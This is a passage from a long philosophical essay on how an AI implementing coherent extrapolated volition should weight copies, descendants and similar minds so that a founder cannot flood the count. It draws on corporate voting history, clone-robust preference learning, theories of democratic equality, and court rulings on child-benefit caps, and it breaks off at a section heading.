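American companies faced a similar problem in the early 19th century. Many limited the votes of large shareholders, according to *Voting Rights in Corporate Governance* (2024), a legal history. One charter, in the Maryland State Archives' *Session Laws, 1811*, gave shareholders one vote each for their first two shares and then one vote for every two shares up to ten. Beyond that, the number of shares needed for each vote kept rising, and nobody could have more than 30 votes.

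Under this scale, a shareholder reached the limit at 190 shares. Someone who owned 1,000 shares had 30 votes, but could get 1,000 votes by registering two shares in each of 500 names. The people who lent their names, called straw holders, voted as the real owner wished. Rival factions in Britain's East India Company had already used this trick in the 1760s. There, £500 of stock gave its owner one vote and a larger holding gave no more, so the factions divided large holdings among their supporters before elections.

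Courts usually relied on the company's books. In *In re Barker*, an 1831 case in New York, the court let Jacob Barker vote on 35 shares that he held in trust for his young children, because the shares were in his name. The Supreme Court of Louisiana also accepted trustees' votes in 1850, but it said that votes might be rejected if a challenger proved that the trusts all benefited one person, or benefited shareholders who had already reached the voting limit.

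Judges did sometimes look past the named shareholders to the real owner. In *Ex parte Holmes* (1826), trustees held stock for the company itself, and the New York Supreme Court ruled that the directors could not use it to control an election. That arrangement was easier to expose than shares split among 500 friends, two each.

Another charter in the Maryland State Archives combined the 30-vote limit with a waiting period, under which shares carried no vote until the shareholder had held them for two months. This would have stopped only people who split their shares at the last minute, and a waiting period for copies' votes would have the same limitation.

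Bodenhorn's *Voting Rights, Share Concentration, and Leverage at Nineteenth-Century US Banks* found that limits on large shareholders' votes encouraged more diffuse ownership. Some of that diffusion may have existed only on paper, since straw holders also make ownership look more diffuse.

By 1900, one vote per share had largely replaced these limits. Historians disagree about why, so we can't assume that straw holders defeated them. *Voting Rights in Corporate Governance* suggests that large investors wanted more votes to protect themselves against managers, who had learned to collect small shareholders' votes by proxy.

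Front founders would be more dependable than straw shareholders in one respect, because they have nothing more to do after signing the contracts. The AI extrapolates the children's wishes whatever the founder thinks of them, whereas a straw shareholder can betray the real owner at every election by not voting as instructed.

### Discounting minds that resemble one another

Fronts would be useless if weights depended only on the minds themselves and not on their ancestry. A commenter on the Dr. Evil story suggested weighting each mind by how much it differs from the minds the AI has already scanned. Together, the trillion Dr. Evils would then count for slightly more than one person.

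As the commenter described it, this rule depends on the order of scanning, since the first person scanned has nobody to resemble. A fairer version compares everyone with everyone else. Similarity runs from 0 for two minds with nothing in common to 1 for identical minds. Each person's weight is 1 divided by the sum of their similarities to everybody, including themselves. Someone who resembles nobody else has a weight of 1. If *n* identical copies resemble nobody else, each has a weight of 1/*n*, and their combined weight is 1.

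A thought experiment in Wei Dai's *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* (2009) gives some support to discounting exact copies. A hundred identical simulations of our world are running, and the operators are short of money. They can keep one for certain, or take a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and otherwise lose them all. If every copy has full value, the two choices are equally good. Wei Dai would keep one for certain and guesses that most people would agree, because additional identical copies seem to add very little.

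One commenter attributed this preference to ordinary risk aversion. Another replied that people usually avoid risking money because their last $100 is worth less to them than their first. One would still have to explain why the hundredth copy is worth less than the first. The intuition also concerns exact copies. Wei Dai expected much more disagreement about minds that are merely similar, and nearly all human beings are similar in some ways.

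The best-developed method of this kind comes from language model training. Developers often show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the model on a score that fits those choices. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that adding a near-duplicate of one answer can substantially change the scores the standard method produces. They therefore weight each answer by the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data.

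Suppose the possible answers fill a square with sides of length 1, and the data contain answers at three of its corners. Weighting by resemblance gives 37.5% each to the answers at (1, 1) and (0, 0), and 25% to the answer at (1, 0). If someone adds a near-copy of the (1, 1) answer at (0.9, 1), the combined weight of the original and the copy rises from 37.5% to 42%. Counting every answer equally would have raised it from a third to a half.

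Procaccia and colleagues proved that, with these weights, adding an answer changes the scores as little as one likes if it is close enough to an existing answer. This holds if people's opinions of answers vary smoothly with the distance between them and the data reflect how often people prefer each answer. They also tested the method on descriptions of Paris, using a language model in place of human judges. Adding near-duplicates changed the standard method's top-scoring topic from romance to art, but the weighted method's scores for each topic stayed about the same.

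The guarantee doesn't protect against Dr. Evil, because it covers duplicate options, not duplicate people. If a trillion copies of him were among the judges, they would make almost all the choices, and the method would accurately learn which answers he prefers. To apply it to CEV, the designers would have to treat minds as points in a space and decide which minds are possible and what makes two of them close. Wei Dai raised a similar objection when a commenter suggested extrapolating all possible humans instead of the existing ones, which was that whoever defines the range of possible human minds can choose the result.

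### Twins, popular views and eccentrics

Resemblance weighting gives identical twins less weight for a similarity neither chose. If their similarity is 0.8 and they resemble nobody else, each has 1 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.56 units of weight. Together they have 1.11 units, while two unrelated people have 2. A lineage cap with a high limit would leave both twins at full weight.

The effect on popular views is much larger. Suppose a million people have thought carefully about how the future should go and have independently reached much the same conclusion, so that any two of them have a similarity of 0.5. Each person gets about two millionths of a unit, and together they get about two units. An eccentric whom nobody resembles gets one unit, half as much as the million combined. A commenter on the original suggestion compared it to an election with one vote per party, in which believers in Time Cube,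 a crank theory that every day is really four days, would have nearly as much influence as the Democrats.

The problem is worse for CEV than for an election, since CEV looks for what people would agree on after reflection. If the AI measured similarity between extrapolated volitions, people would lose weight by coming to agree. If everyone but one person converged on the same view, the one dissenter would have half the total weight.

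The commenter who proposed the rule saw that it would favour outliers and hoped that they might cancel one another out. Natural outliers may do so, but someone could create ones that don't. Dr. Evil, who has room for a few hundred uploads, could build 300 minds instead of copying himself. They would have almost nothing in common with each other or anyone else, except that they would all want the world arranged to his taste. If ordinary people have a similarity of 0.01 to one another, all 8.2 billion of them together have about 100 units of weight. His 300 minds would have close to 300 units, or about 75% of the total, and he wouldn't need compression.

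Splitting therefore also works against resemblance weighting. The method limits the weight of a cluster of similar minds, so someone can gain weight by making one cluster look like many. Instead of using front founders, as they would to split a lineage, they can give the minds the same goal and vary whatever else the AI measures. A rule that grouped minds by who decided they should exist would put all 300 in one lineage.

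Weighting by similarity works better if the AI compares memories instead of wishes. Dr. Evil's copies all remember the same childhood, but a million people who reached the same view independently have different memories. Comparing memories would therefore leave popular opinions at full weight and reduce twins' weight much less. But it would miss a magnate's commissioned children, who have separate memories, and a designer could evade it by giving each digital mind a different invented past. Shared memories are good evidence of copying, so they can help identify a lineage even if they shouldn't directly determine anyone's weight.

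### When there is no exact number of minds

Equal counting, lineage caps and resemblance weighting all assume that the AI can tell where one mind ends and another begins. In *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue that the number of conscious subjects may not always be a definite whole number. They use "subject" to mean a set of experiences that occur together, as when someone tastes a cake while remembering a holiday.

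They borrow an example from the philosopher Luke Roelofs, in which someone joins two conscious brains by adding one neural connection at a time until they form a single mind. Unless the number of subjects stays the same, it must either drop suddenly from two to one or change gradually. A sudden drop seems implausible because one extra connection makes little physical difference. The Hogan twins are a similar real case, since their brains partly overlap and they can report each other's sensory experiences.

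One objection is that nobody can imagine having two experiences that are neither quite together nor quite apart. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that the demand to imagine this is contradictory. To imagine both experiences in the ordinary way, a person would have to bring them together in one mind, but in this case they are not fully together. Failing to imagine it is therefore no evidence that it is impossible.

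Their most relevant example is an AI that consists of a large system in orbit and 200 robots on the ground, each with its own processor. If the parts are tightly connected, the AI is plausibly one subject. If they communicate only occasionally, there may be 201 subjects. At intermediate levels of connection, there may be no correct number, and saying there are 101 subjects would wrongly suggest something like 101 ordinary people.

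This problem differs from hidden parentage, where there is a fact for the AI to discover about whether a founder is using fronts. If the number of subjects is indeterminate, the AI can't discover it, however intelligent it is. The designers could weight persons or decision-makers instead of conscious subjects, but Schwitzgebel and Nelson expect most other definitions to have the same difficulty.

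Replacing similarity with degree of connection in the resemblance formula does not solve the problem. The combined weight of two brains would fall smoothly from two units to one as they joined. But if every pair of the 201 processors were half connected, the formula would give them about two units in total, while a simple average of 1 and 201 gives 101, and nothing about the system shows which figure is right.

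Whether an AI with 200 robots counts as one individual or 200 makes almost no difference in a world of 8.2 billion people. With a trillion robots, equal counting could give it anything from one vote to more than 99% of the weight. Its designer could also loosen the connections between the robots just before the count and tighten them again afterwards, without lying to anyone. As with dormant copies, a cap makes the exact count matter less. A share cap of 0.01% would apply to the whole system, since all its parts have the same designer.

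## Equal moral standing and equal weight

A cap makes the exact number of copies less important only because each copy in a very large lineage has hardly any weight. Many people would object that this treats Dr. Evil's uploads as lesser beings. Their objection has four steps:

1. All persons have equal moral standing, however they came to exist.
2. Persons with equal standing are entitled to equal influence over a future they share.
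3. A lineage cap gives some persons less influence than others because of how they came to exist.
4. So a lineage cap denies some persons equal standing.

The conclusion follows from the other three claims, so anyone who defends caps has to reject or qualify at least one of them.

### Equal status, unequal treatment

Bostrom and Shulman suggest a principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, under which two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in how they came into existence (their ontogeny). A billionaire's hundredth child by surrogacy therefore has the same status as an only child.

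The views of Mary Anne Warren and Shelly Kagan are possible exceptions. Warren holds that pets and human babies gain status from their relationships with beings who already have it. Kagan thinks a severely cognitively disabled human has a higher status than an animal with similar abilities, because the process that produced the human could easily have produced someone with typical abilities. Both exceptions raise a being's status, and neither would lower anyone's status for having many siblings.

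One could instead deny that copies are separate persons, which would fit Dearnaley's rule that they share one vote. But this doesn't help defend a cap on ordinary families, since a founder's children are clearly separate people. Dearnaley now thinks that only humans should vote, though in *After Alignment*, a dialogue with Seth Herd, he recalls assuming for several years that AIs should have more votes than humans, in proportion to the logarithm of their intelligence.

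Bostrom and Shulman accept equal status and still allow unequal treatment. A doctor may give a life-saving treatment to the younger of two patients because she will benefit more from it, and a parent may put their own child first. Their example closest to a lineage cap is a limit on the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, which would discourage such copying and reduce the damage if it happened anyway. Lineage caps have the same two aims, but they also apply to people whose creation broke no law. Bostrom and Shulman also require "overriding practical reasons" for this kind of discrimination. Preventing one founder from taking over the future is such a reason, but a family of 30 poses no such threat, so their argument supports only high caps.

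### An equal say that everyone can see

Thomas Christiano is a well-known defender of the claim that equal standing requires equal influence. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011), he starts from the fact that people disagree about justice, and therefore about how to treat one another as equals. He argues that a society must treat its members as equals in a way that each of them can see, which requires giving everyone an equal say in collective decisions, along with liberal rights and an economic minimum. In a passage from his book quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Constitution of Equality*, he adds that people can recognise that their thinking about their own interests and about justice is fallible and biased.

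The political philosopher Niko Kolodny bases his argument for equal influence on an objection to social hierarchy. In his view, people who have more influence over common decisions stand above those who have less, even if the decisions turn out well for everyone.

Christiano thinks an equal say is most suitable when people have roughly equal stakes. His clearest case is a "common world", in which nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are connected with nearly all of everyone else's. He thinks many modern states are common worlds. A superintelligence that shaped the whole future would connect people's interests even more closely, so his argument applies to CEV at least as well as to a state.

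Christiano also allows no small exceptions. He thinks that if a legislature barred even one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two, that could justify overturning its decision. So pointing out that one unit of weight among billions hardly matters does not answer him.

Extrapolation removes part of his reason for an equal say, since the AI would correct many of people's mistakes and biases. But people might still disagree afterwards, and they would have to accept the weighting rule beforehand. Anyone can understand a promise that each person counts once, even though nobody can check an extrapolation of eight billion minds. Most capping formulas would not make it this clear how each person is counted. A share cap with a high limit does better because almost everybody can see that they count in full, although a copy of Dr. Evil can also see that it doesn't.

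Kolodny's concern about hierarchy applies to both capping and equal counting. A cap gives each copy less influence than any ordinary person. Equal counting gives each copy the same weight as each neighbour, but it lets the founder who made a trillion copies decide which side wins. Both philosophers focus mainly on how the members of a society should share power. They give strong reasons for counting members equally once the membership is settled, but much less guidance for cases where one member can choose how many others there will be.

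### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, deny that equal standing implies equal influence. They argue that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it, meaning how much the outcome would affect their interests. Strong feelings alone don't give someone a stake. On this view, citizens should have equal votes in national elections because their stakes are roughly equal, and outsiders should have no vote on purely local matters.

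Suppose 60 villagers would each gain one unit of well-being from a new road and 40 would each lose three. In an ordinary vote the road wins by 60 to 40, although it does twice as much harm as good. If each vote is weighted by the voter's stake, the road loses by 120 to 60. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove more generally that if everyone votes for their own interests, and each vote is weighted by how much the choice between two options affects the voter, the weighted majority always prefers the option with the greater total benefit. This still holds if the total gives priority to people who are badly off, as long as the weights do too.

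One reply to Christiano is that equal power can let many people's small interests outweigh a few people's large ones, so it doesn't give everyone's interests equal consideration. If this is right, two people can have equal moral standing but unequal weight.

However, the stakes view doesn't justify a lineage cap. A copy of Dr. Evil that will live in the future the AI creates has about as much at stake as anyone else, and so does a sperm donor's five-hundredth child, so both should count in full on this view. At most, very recent copies might have a little less to lose. Schwitzgebel remarks in *New in Draft*, a 2026 blog post that excerpts one of his papers, that the death of a day-old duplicate seems much less tragic than an ordinary death, but becomes more serious as the duplicate diverges from the original. That might justify a temporary discount for new copies, but not for children.

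Weighting by stakes would also give founders another way to gain power. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being than a human can from the same resources. One way to create super-beneficiaries is to run digital minds very fast. At a thousand times human speed, 8.2 million minds would have as much experience as 8.2 billion people over the same period, so a founder who created that many might gain half the total weight.

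Shulman and Bostrom also discuss methods that give every agent an equal say, however strong its preferences are. These would mostly prevent a founder from gaining influence by designing minds with enormously strong preferences. But they might give a digital thermostat as much say as a person, and they would not stop a founder who creates many minds instead. A lineage cap would limit both strategies because it bounds the lineage's total weight.

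Those who want to weight votes disagree on how to do it. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby object to Brighouse and Fleurbaey's criterion and defend one based on personal autonomy. Brighouse and Fleurbaey consider whether parents should have extra votes as trustees for their children, and conclude that the whole electorate can represent children on the main political questions. They see no reason to give a parent of many children more power than a parent of few. CEV counts children directly, so it doesn't need trustees, but their argument does answer the parent in the Arbital comments who wanted extra weight on behalf of descendants who don't exist yet.

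### Whose influence is unequal?

A cap reduces the weight of each member of a large lineage, but what members can achieve also depends on who agrees with them. If all of Dr. Evil's copies want a forest left standing, their wish has the weight of about 820,000 people. That is more support than many unusual wishes have, though far less than a trillion unrelated people would have. A copy that disagrees with the others is much worse off, because it has almost no weight of its own and no allies in its lineage.

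The founder's influence is harder to measure. Brighouse and Fleurbaey distinguish legitimate from illegitimate ways of having more influence than one's stake warrants. Influence is legitimate if voters have thought about someone's publicly stated reasons and accepted them. Threats, bribes and manipulation are illegitimate, and so is influence that comes only from charisma. They don't discuss creating new voters, but this seems illegitimate too, because a founder who makes a trillion people who already agree with him hasn't persuaded anyone. Raising a child is less clear, since children eventually consider their parents' reasons and often reject them.

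Brighouse and Fleurbaey want societies to eliminate or counteract illegitimate influence. Once the copies exist, taking away the founder's vote would achieve almost nothing, since it is one in a trillion. A cap can counteract his influence only by reducing the weight of the copies, who did not choose to be made.

### When someone can choose the number of claimants

In *Strange Intelligence* (2026), Schwitzgebel argues that systems of individual rights depend on stable, countable persons. He made the same point with his fission-fusion monster in *How Robots and Monsters Might Break* (2015).

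In the excerpt in *New in Draft*, an AI scientist called Shriya duplicates herself. Schwitzgebel thinks the duplicate should have the same rights as Shriya and probably half her money. Otherwise Shriya, who hates housework, could create a miserable housekeeper with no means of leaving. But if duplicates can vote, a rich "Robo-Elon" could make a million duplicates of himself just before an election. A seven-year wait, like the one many immigrants face, would only delay the chaos by a few elections. Even if each AI could split only once a year, the population could grow a thousandfold in a decade. Schwitzgebel concludes that a society must either risk chaos or treat the duplicates worse than they seem to deserve.

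He also describes cases between copying and birth, where AI parents might choose a ready-made toddler or adolescent from a library and add their own variations. Dearnaley's rule gives children a full vote and makes copies share one, so it would need a dividing line somewhere in this range, and founders could design minds that fall just on the favourable side. A lineage cap doesn't need such a line because it counts both copies and children as part of their founder's lineage.

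A stranger version of the problem arises in the philosophy of personal identity. David Lewis and others have defended the view that if one person is going to split into two, two people already share that body before the split. *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* (Briggs and Nolan 2015) applies this view to six friends sharing a pie. A sixth of the pie gives each friend 32 units of enjoyment, and each further slice gives half as much as the one before, so a whole pie gives 63. One of the friends is due to split into 100 people next week, so on Lewis's view there are already 105 people at the table. Sharing the pie equally produces 105 × 32 = 3,360 units in total, while giving all of it to that friend produces 100 × 63 = 6,300. Maximising total enjoyment therefore means giving the other five friends nothing.

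If the AI counted people in this way, Dr. Evil wouldn't need any storage, because he would only have to schedule a split into a trillion people for after the AI had run. The AI can avoid this by counting only the minds that are separate when it runs. Briggs and Nolan reject counting at a single time as a basis for morality, because what happens at other times also matters. That objection has less force against a weighting rule, which only has to settle who takes part in one decision. But counting at a single time still rewards anyone who splits just beforehand.

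Briggs and Nolan also consider accepting the conclusion about the pie. Bentham and Mill had to persuade a sceptical public that everyone mattered, whether slave or free, female or male, and perhaps people who temporarily share a body are the next case. A defender of equal weight could say the same about Dr. Evil's uploads. This argument is convincing about moral status but weaker about weight, because giving women the vote did not enable anyone to create new voters who would vote as he wished.

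Equal claims survive fission if one person can have the thing claimed without leaving less for others. A trillion copies can all have a right not to be tortured without weakening anyone else's right. Weight is different because the shares always add up to 100%. Each new claimant with a full share reduces everyone else's, so a founder who decides how many claimants there are also decides how much weight his neighbours keep.

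*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that the law count "A-corps", registered legal entities that stay the same while the AIs acting for them copy, split and vanish. A registry could also assign weight to A-corps, but a legal fiction designed to track responsibility doesn't settle what we owe to any conscious minds inside it. *Artificial Persons* (2026) raises the possibility of separate constitutions for humans and artificial persons, who would deal with each other somewhat as nations do. In a CEV, each group might then govern its own part of the universe and need little influence over the other's. Somebody would still have to decide how much each group gets, and whether to divide it by individual or by lineage.

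### Protection without much weight

The objection from equal standing is less serious if people whose volitions get little weight can still live well. Writers on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) accept something like this for animals, whose volitions get no weight but who could rely on the bargaining power of committed vegans.

The Arbital article gives further reasons for leaving other mammals out of the extrapolation base. Including them from the start could make a mistake permanent. Extrapolated animals might want something terrible, such as a world in which they rule as god-emperors over other, suffering animals. And if most people don't care about animals, it seems fair that those who do should use some of their own influence to protect them.

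This is less reassuring for persons. A small minority can protect animals because the majority has little to lose, but people may gain a great deal by dominating other people or taking resources that those people need. Uploads in a capped lineage are exactly the kind of minds that the selfish 90% in the article's slavery example would want to own, and would enjoy owning enough to outbid the minority who object.

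Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give a trustee power on behalf of someone who can't represent their own interests, but they want everyone else to represent themselves, because people have an interest in running their own lives and in others recognising that they can. An upload that is as capable as any other adult would lose something even if its guardians were kind. There is also some evidence that guardians do worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* cites research showing that African Americans obtained many more benefits from the state after they regained the right to vote in 1965. The copies could still be neglected out of indifference, though not out of ignorance, because an extrapolating AI would know what they need.

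Designers could also make low weight more painful. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* imagines campaign bots trained to post political messages. Being silenced might feel like suffocation to such a bot. A founder could create people who suffer terribly unless they have a full share of influence, and then cite their suffering as a reason to lift the cap. Under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle, strong feelings alone would not justify giving these people more power, but real suffering would affect their interests and so might count.

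Material needs should be easier to satisfy. The same *Comment* points out that 0.01% of the resources humanity could reach in space is more than our world contains. A capped lineage that received resources in proportion to its weight could be very rich, although Dr. Evil's would have to share its wealth among a trillion people. Wealth doesn't help anyone whose wishes concern the whole future, such as a founder's descendants who believe that nobody anywhere should eat meat.

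A CEV could also guarantee certain protections to everyone regardless of weight. Christiano's theory provides a precedent, since it holds that a democratic decision loses its authority if it clearly violates basic rights. However, someone would have to choose the protections, and Yudkowsky designed CEV partly so that programmers wouldn't have to make such choices. Protecting everyone from torture, killing and enslavement would be a small departure from that aim. It seems worth making, because a cap without these protections could leave a trillion people dependent on the goodwill of others. The same protections would cover the original 8.2 billion people if the designers chose to count every individual equally and a founder's copies took over.

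### If most people come from one founder

A defender of equal weight can reply that if most people are one founder's offspring, the future should mostly go as those people wish. They will have to live in it, and descending from someone else gives other people no special claim to it.

This reply becomes more persuasive as a lineage ages. Suppose a lineage grows slowly to a trillion people over 10,000 years, with its own languages, religions and political parties, while everyone else still numbers 8.2 billion. A share cap of 0.01% would leave those 8.2 billion with 99.99% of the weight, and a founder who lived ten millennia ago would be hard to offer the trillion as a justification. A cap is much easier to defend when it applies to copies that someone made last week, in time for the count, and that still agree about everything.

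The usual arguments for majority rule also fit Dr. Evil's copies badly. One is Condorcet's jury theorem, explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If voters are each more likely to be right than wrong and decide independently, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. With 10,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But 10,000 copies that all think alike are right only 51% of the time, the same as a single copy. Other arguments for majority rule depend on nobody knowing in advance how often they will be on the losing side, but Dr. Evil's neighbours do know.

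Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that majority rule can conflict with political equality itself. On his account, the majoritarian view leaves out the power that comes from numbers, so it cannot explain why members of a persistent minority are unequal even though they have equal votes.

His argument supports protecting a minority from permanent defeat, but not leaving the majority with almost no power. A share cap of 30% would stop Dr. Evil's copies from outweighing everyone else and give each copy about 4,000 times as much weight as a cap of 0.01% would, though each would still count for only about 1/285 of a person. With a trillion copies and 8.2 billion others, no cap that keeps one founder from controlling the outcome can give each copy anything close to equal weight.

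### Letting the extrapolated volitions choose the weights

The designers might leave the choice of rule to the people whom the AI extrapolates. In Arbital's account of CEV, the extrapolated volitions of living humans already determine whether to include the dead, other mammals or intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe. A two-tier procedure would settle the weighting of lineages in the same way. The AI would first extrapolate an initial group of people and ask them only what weight everyone should have. It would then apply their answer and run the full CEV.

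It is difficult to decide who counts in the first tier. Political theorists call a version of this the boundary problem, which *Democracy for the 21th Century* (2015) describes as the question of who should be eligible to take part in which decisions. A vote can't settle it because the electorate is itself in dispute. If Dr. Evil's copies count equally in the first tier, they hold 99.2% of the weight and can vote to keep it. If they are capped at 0.01%, everyone else holds 99.99% and can vote to keep the cap. When each side votes in its own interest, the first tier confirms whatever rule it started with. Adding an earlier tier to choose the first tier's weights raises the same question.

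If ordinary people care about fairness on reflection, they might decide to give the copies more weight. Starting with a cap seems safer because fair-minded people can lift it if it is unjust, whereas an unreformed Dr. Evil would never give back control he gained under equal counting.

But that reasoning can justify too much, as the Arbital article acknowledges in its discussion of animals. The AI's builders could have it extrapolate only them, confident that their extrapolated selves would include everyone else if that were right. The article relies instead on fairness to those who are present and could object to being left out. Archived copies can't object, but they could object as strongly as anyone if they were running, so a founder could strengthen their claim by switching them on. Shulman and Bostrom similarly worry that setting weights by bargaining power comes close to "might makes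 right".

The Arbital article also proposes a check that doesn't involve lineages. After extrapolating everyone's volition, the AI checks whether the project's contributors, weighted by their contributions, would reject the result as too horrible to allow under their own extrapolated volitions. If they would, the AI runs a fallback that leaves out any part of a person's volition that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power. The AI applies the same check to the fallback, and shuts down if the contributors would reject that too.

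The fallback would probably stop Dr. Evil, because it would discard most of what his copies want. It might not stop the well-meaning founder whose trillion copies believe the future should contain as many people as possible. Those copies care about others, so the fallback would keep them, and the contributors might not find a very crowded future horrible enough to veto. The veto also gives contributors a power that nobody else has, so the CEV literature has already considered unequal influence at one stage as a safeguard. A lineage cap in the first tier would be another example.

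Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle could end the regress, because it uses stakes to determine both who takes part and how much each person counts. But the designers would have to adopt that principle without a vote, and it would give Dr. Evil's copies full weight once they were awake. With a high share cap in the first tier, the designers could at least treat almost everyone alive today equally and leave the cap open to revision. To give the copies equal weight, the other 8.2 billion people would have to agree to reduce their combined share from 99.99% to 0.8%. They might prefer to raise the copies' share gradually, but the copies could largely decide the remaining steps once they held most of the weight.

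## Whether a cap wrongs members of large families

A girl born into a lineage that has already reached its cap will have less influence over the AI than a classmate from a small family, only because her relatives had many children. She did not choose her family and cannot leave it. Even people who think equal moral standing is compatible with unequal weight might say that the cap wrongs her, because other people's decisions reduce her influence.

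Courts have heard much the same complaint about money. American judges upheld it in 1972, and British judges rejected it in 2021.

### Children who lost money because of their parents

Henry Clyde Stokes died in June 1967 of injuries from his job in Louisiana. He had been living with Willie Mae Weber, their child, and the four children of his marriage. Weber gave birth to their second child after he died. Stokes's wife was in a mental hospital, and because he was still married to her, state law did not let him acknowledge Weber's children as his own. Unacknowledged children received workers' compensation only if the maximum payment had not been used up by the other children. Payments to the four children of his marriage reached the maximum, so Weber's two got nothing.

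In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Weber v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co.* (1972), eight of the nine justices found that Louisiana's rule violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Louisiana had argued that the rule protected legitimate families. Justice Powell replied that nobody would avoid an affair because the children might one day miss out on workers' compensation. He wrote that "no child is responsible for his birth", and that penalising the child is an unjust and ineffectual way to deter the parent.

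Justice Rehnquist dissented because he thought the Constitution required only some conceivable reason for the rule. He suggested that Louisiana might have presumed a worker would want the money to go to his legitimate children, or might have wanted fewer disputes about paternity. It might also have hoped to discourage illicit relationships, and Rehnquist didn't think it was the Court's job to judge whether that would work.

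Powell's point about deterrence applies to most parents but not to Dr. Evil. Dr. Evil makes his copies only for their weight, so a cap removes his reason for making them. A couple with five children almost certainly didn't have them to influence an AI, so reducing the children's weight would deter nobody. The ruling is therefore a stronger argument against a cap low enough to affect ordinary families. The injustice remains in both cases, because the copies are no more responsible for their existence than Weber's children were.

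Louisiana's compensation law also contained something close to a lineage cap. One child received 32.5% of the dead parent's wages, two shared 46.25%, and three or more shared 65%, so four children would get about 16% each and six about 11%. Nobody in the case challenged that ceiling. The Court objected to how the state ranked children beneath it, so its reasoning counts most directly against a rule that gives a founder's first ten children full weight and later ones none. A cap that all members share equally is more like that unchallenged ceiling.

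The British case was about a cap on benefits that began in April 2017. Low-income families could claim the child element of their benefits for only two children, unless a third or later child was born before the cap began or fell under an exception. The exceptions covered multiple births, some adoptions and children likely to have been conceived through rape. Two single mothers and their children sued. According to *Two child limit challenge*, an account by the charity Child Poverty Action Group, neither mother had planned her latest pregnancy. One couldn't take the pill because of her epilepsy medication, and the other became pregnant while taking it. Both objected to abortion on moral grounds.

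In the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of SC, CB and 8 children)* (2021), all seven judges dismissed their appeal. They accepted that the limit treated children in larger households differently and that the government had to justify this. They found that Parliament legitimately aimed to save public money and to keep the system fair by limiting how far claimants' incomes rose with each extra child. They also held that legal reasoning could not settle whether Parliament had struck the right balance, which was a matter of intense political controversy. The ruling therefore leaves open whether the limit was fair to the children, which the designers of a CEV would need to know.

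The judges also found that the limit was not meant to influence how many children people had. Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court holds ‘two-child’ tax credit limit compatible with ECHR rights* quotes Lord Reed, who gave the judgment, as calling it an ordinary fact of life that couples plan their families knowing their income won't automatically rise with each child. A lineage cap can't rely on the first point, because its purpose is to stop people from creating others to gain influence. A cap also affects children more directly than the benefit limit. Parents received the benefit as a lump sum, which they could spread over all their children or add to by earning more, but nobody can earn extra weight for a child.

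Three families took complaints about the two-child limit to the European Court of Human Rights in December 2021. Parliament has since removed the limit through the *Universal Credit (Removal of Two Child Limit) Act*, which took effect on 6 April 2026. Diana Johnson, a minister, says in the UK Government's press release *Two-child limit scrapped* (2026) that the limit had held children back "through no fault of their own". According to the same release, nearly half of the affected households were not on universal credit when any of their children were born, which is a reason to doubt that parents could have planned around the rule.

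Self (2026), in *Tories vow to ‘save £36bn from welfare’ and reinstate two-child benefit cap*, reports that the Conservatives promised in November to bring back the cap, which they expect to save £3.1 billion a year.

### Owing one's existence to the founder

A defender of caps might argue that a billionaire's hundredth child has no grounds for complaint, because the child would not exist if its father had not planned to have a hundred children, and a life with little weight in a CEV is still worth living.

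This reply draws on the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a baby and gives her child a bad start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, so her decision doesn't make the child she has worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* applies the same reasoning to climate policy. Any large change in policy affects who has children and when, so it probably doesn't make any particular future person better off.

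The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that giving someone a flawed life worth having does not seem to harm them, yet in some cases we are confident that nobody should do it.

Gregory Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals* gives one of the clearest examples. In a society that permits slavery, a couple don't want children, but a rich man offers them $50,000 for a child who will be his slave. They accept so they can buy a yacht. The child's life as a slave is hard but worth living, and the couple would not have conceived the child without the contract.

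Hardly anyone would conclude that the rich man may keep the child. Kavka argues that the couple wrongly use the creation of a person merely as a means to something else. Dr. Evil does the same when he creates a trillion people for their weight. But whatever the couple's motives, the child is entitled to be free because it is a person, and people have that right however they came to exist. Likewise, if members of a large lineage are entitled to equal weight, they keep that entitlement even if they were created as part of a plan.

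The example doesn't prove that they have the entitlement. Slavery wrongs anyone, but it is much less obvious that a small share in a CEV does. The rich man also gains a slave he would not otherwise have had, while a cap gives a founder's neighbours no more weight than they would have had if the founder had done nothing.

The reply also confuses the decision to create people with the decision about how to treat them. Shulman and Bostrom discuss these separately for digital minds that could benefit enormously from resources. They note that once the minds exist, the complications about whether creating them benefits anyone no longer apply. The designers of a CEV are also deciding how to treat people who already exist. The hundredth child would still exist if the designers gave that child a full unit on the day of the count.

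The designers still have a practical reason to refuse to lift the cap. If founders of large families expected the designers to relent whenever the children were innocent, the cap would deter nobody, because the children are always innocent. The designers therefore have to apply it to people who have done nothing wrong. They can defend this by citing what everyone else would otherwise lose, but they can't defend it by telling the people it affects to be grateful for their lives.

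The reply fails outright for many members of large families because they were not born as part of any plan. Neither mother in the British case had planned her latest pregnancy. Other parents may want each child for its own sake and never think about the total.

Older siblings have an even clearer complaint. Suppose a cap gives a lineage at most three units of weight, and a founder and two children have one each. If the founder then has eight more children, each of the 11 members gets about 27% of a unit. The two eldest would have existed anyway, so the later births have made them worse off in this respect.

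### Who should pay for a new claimant

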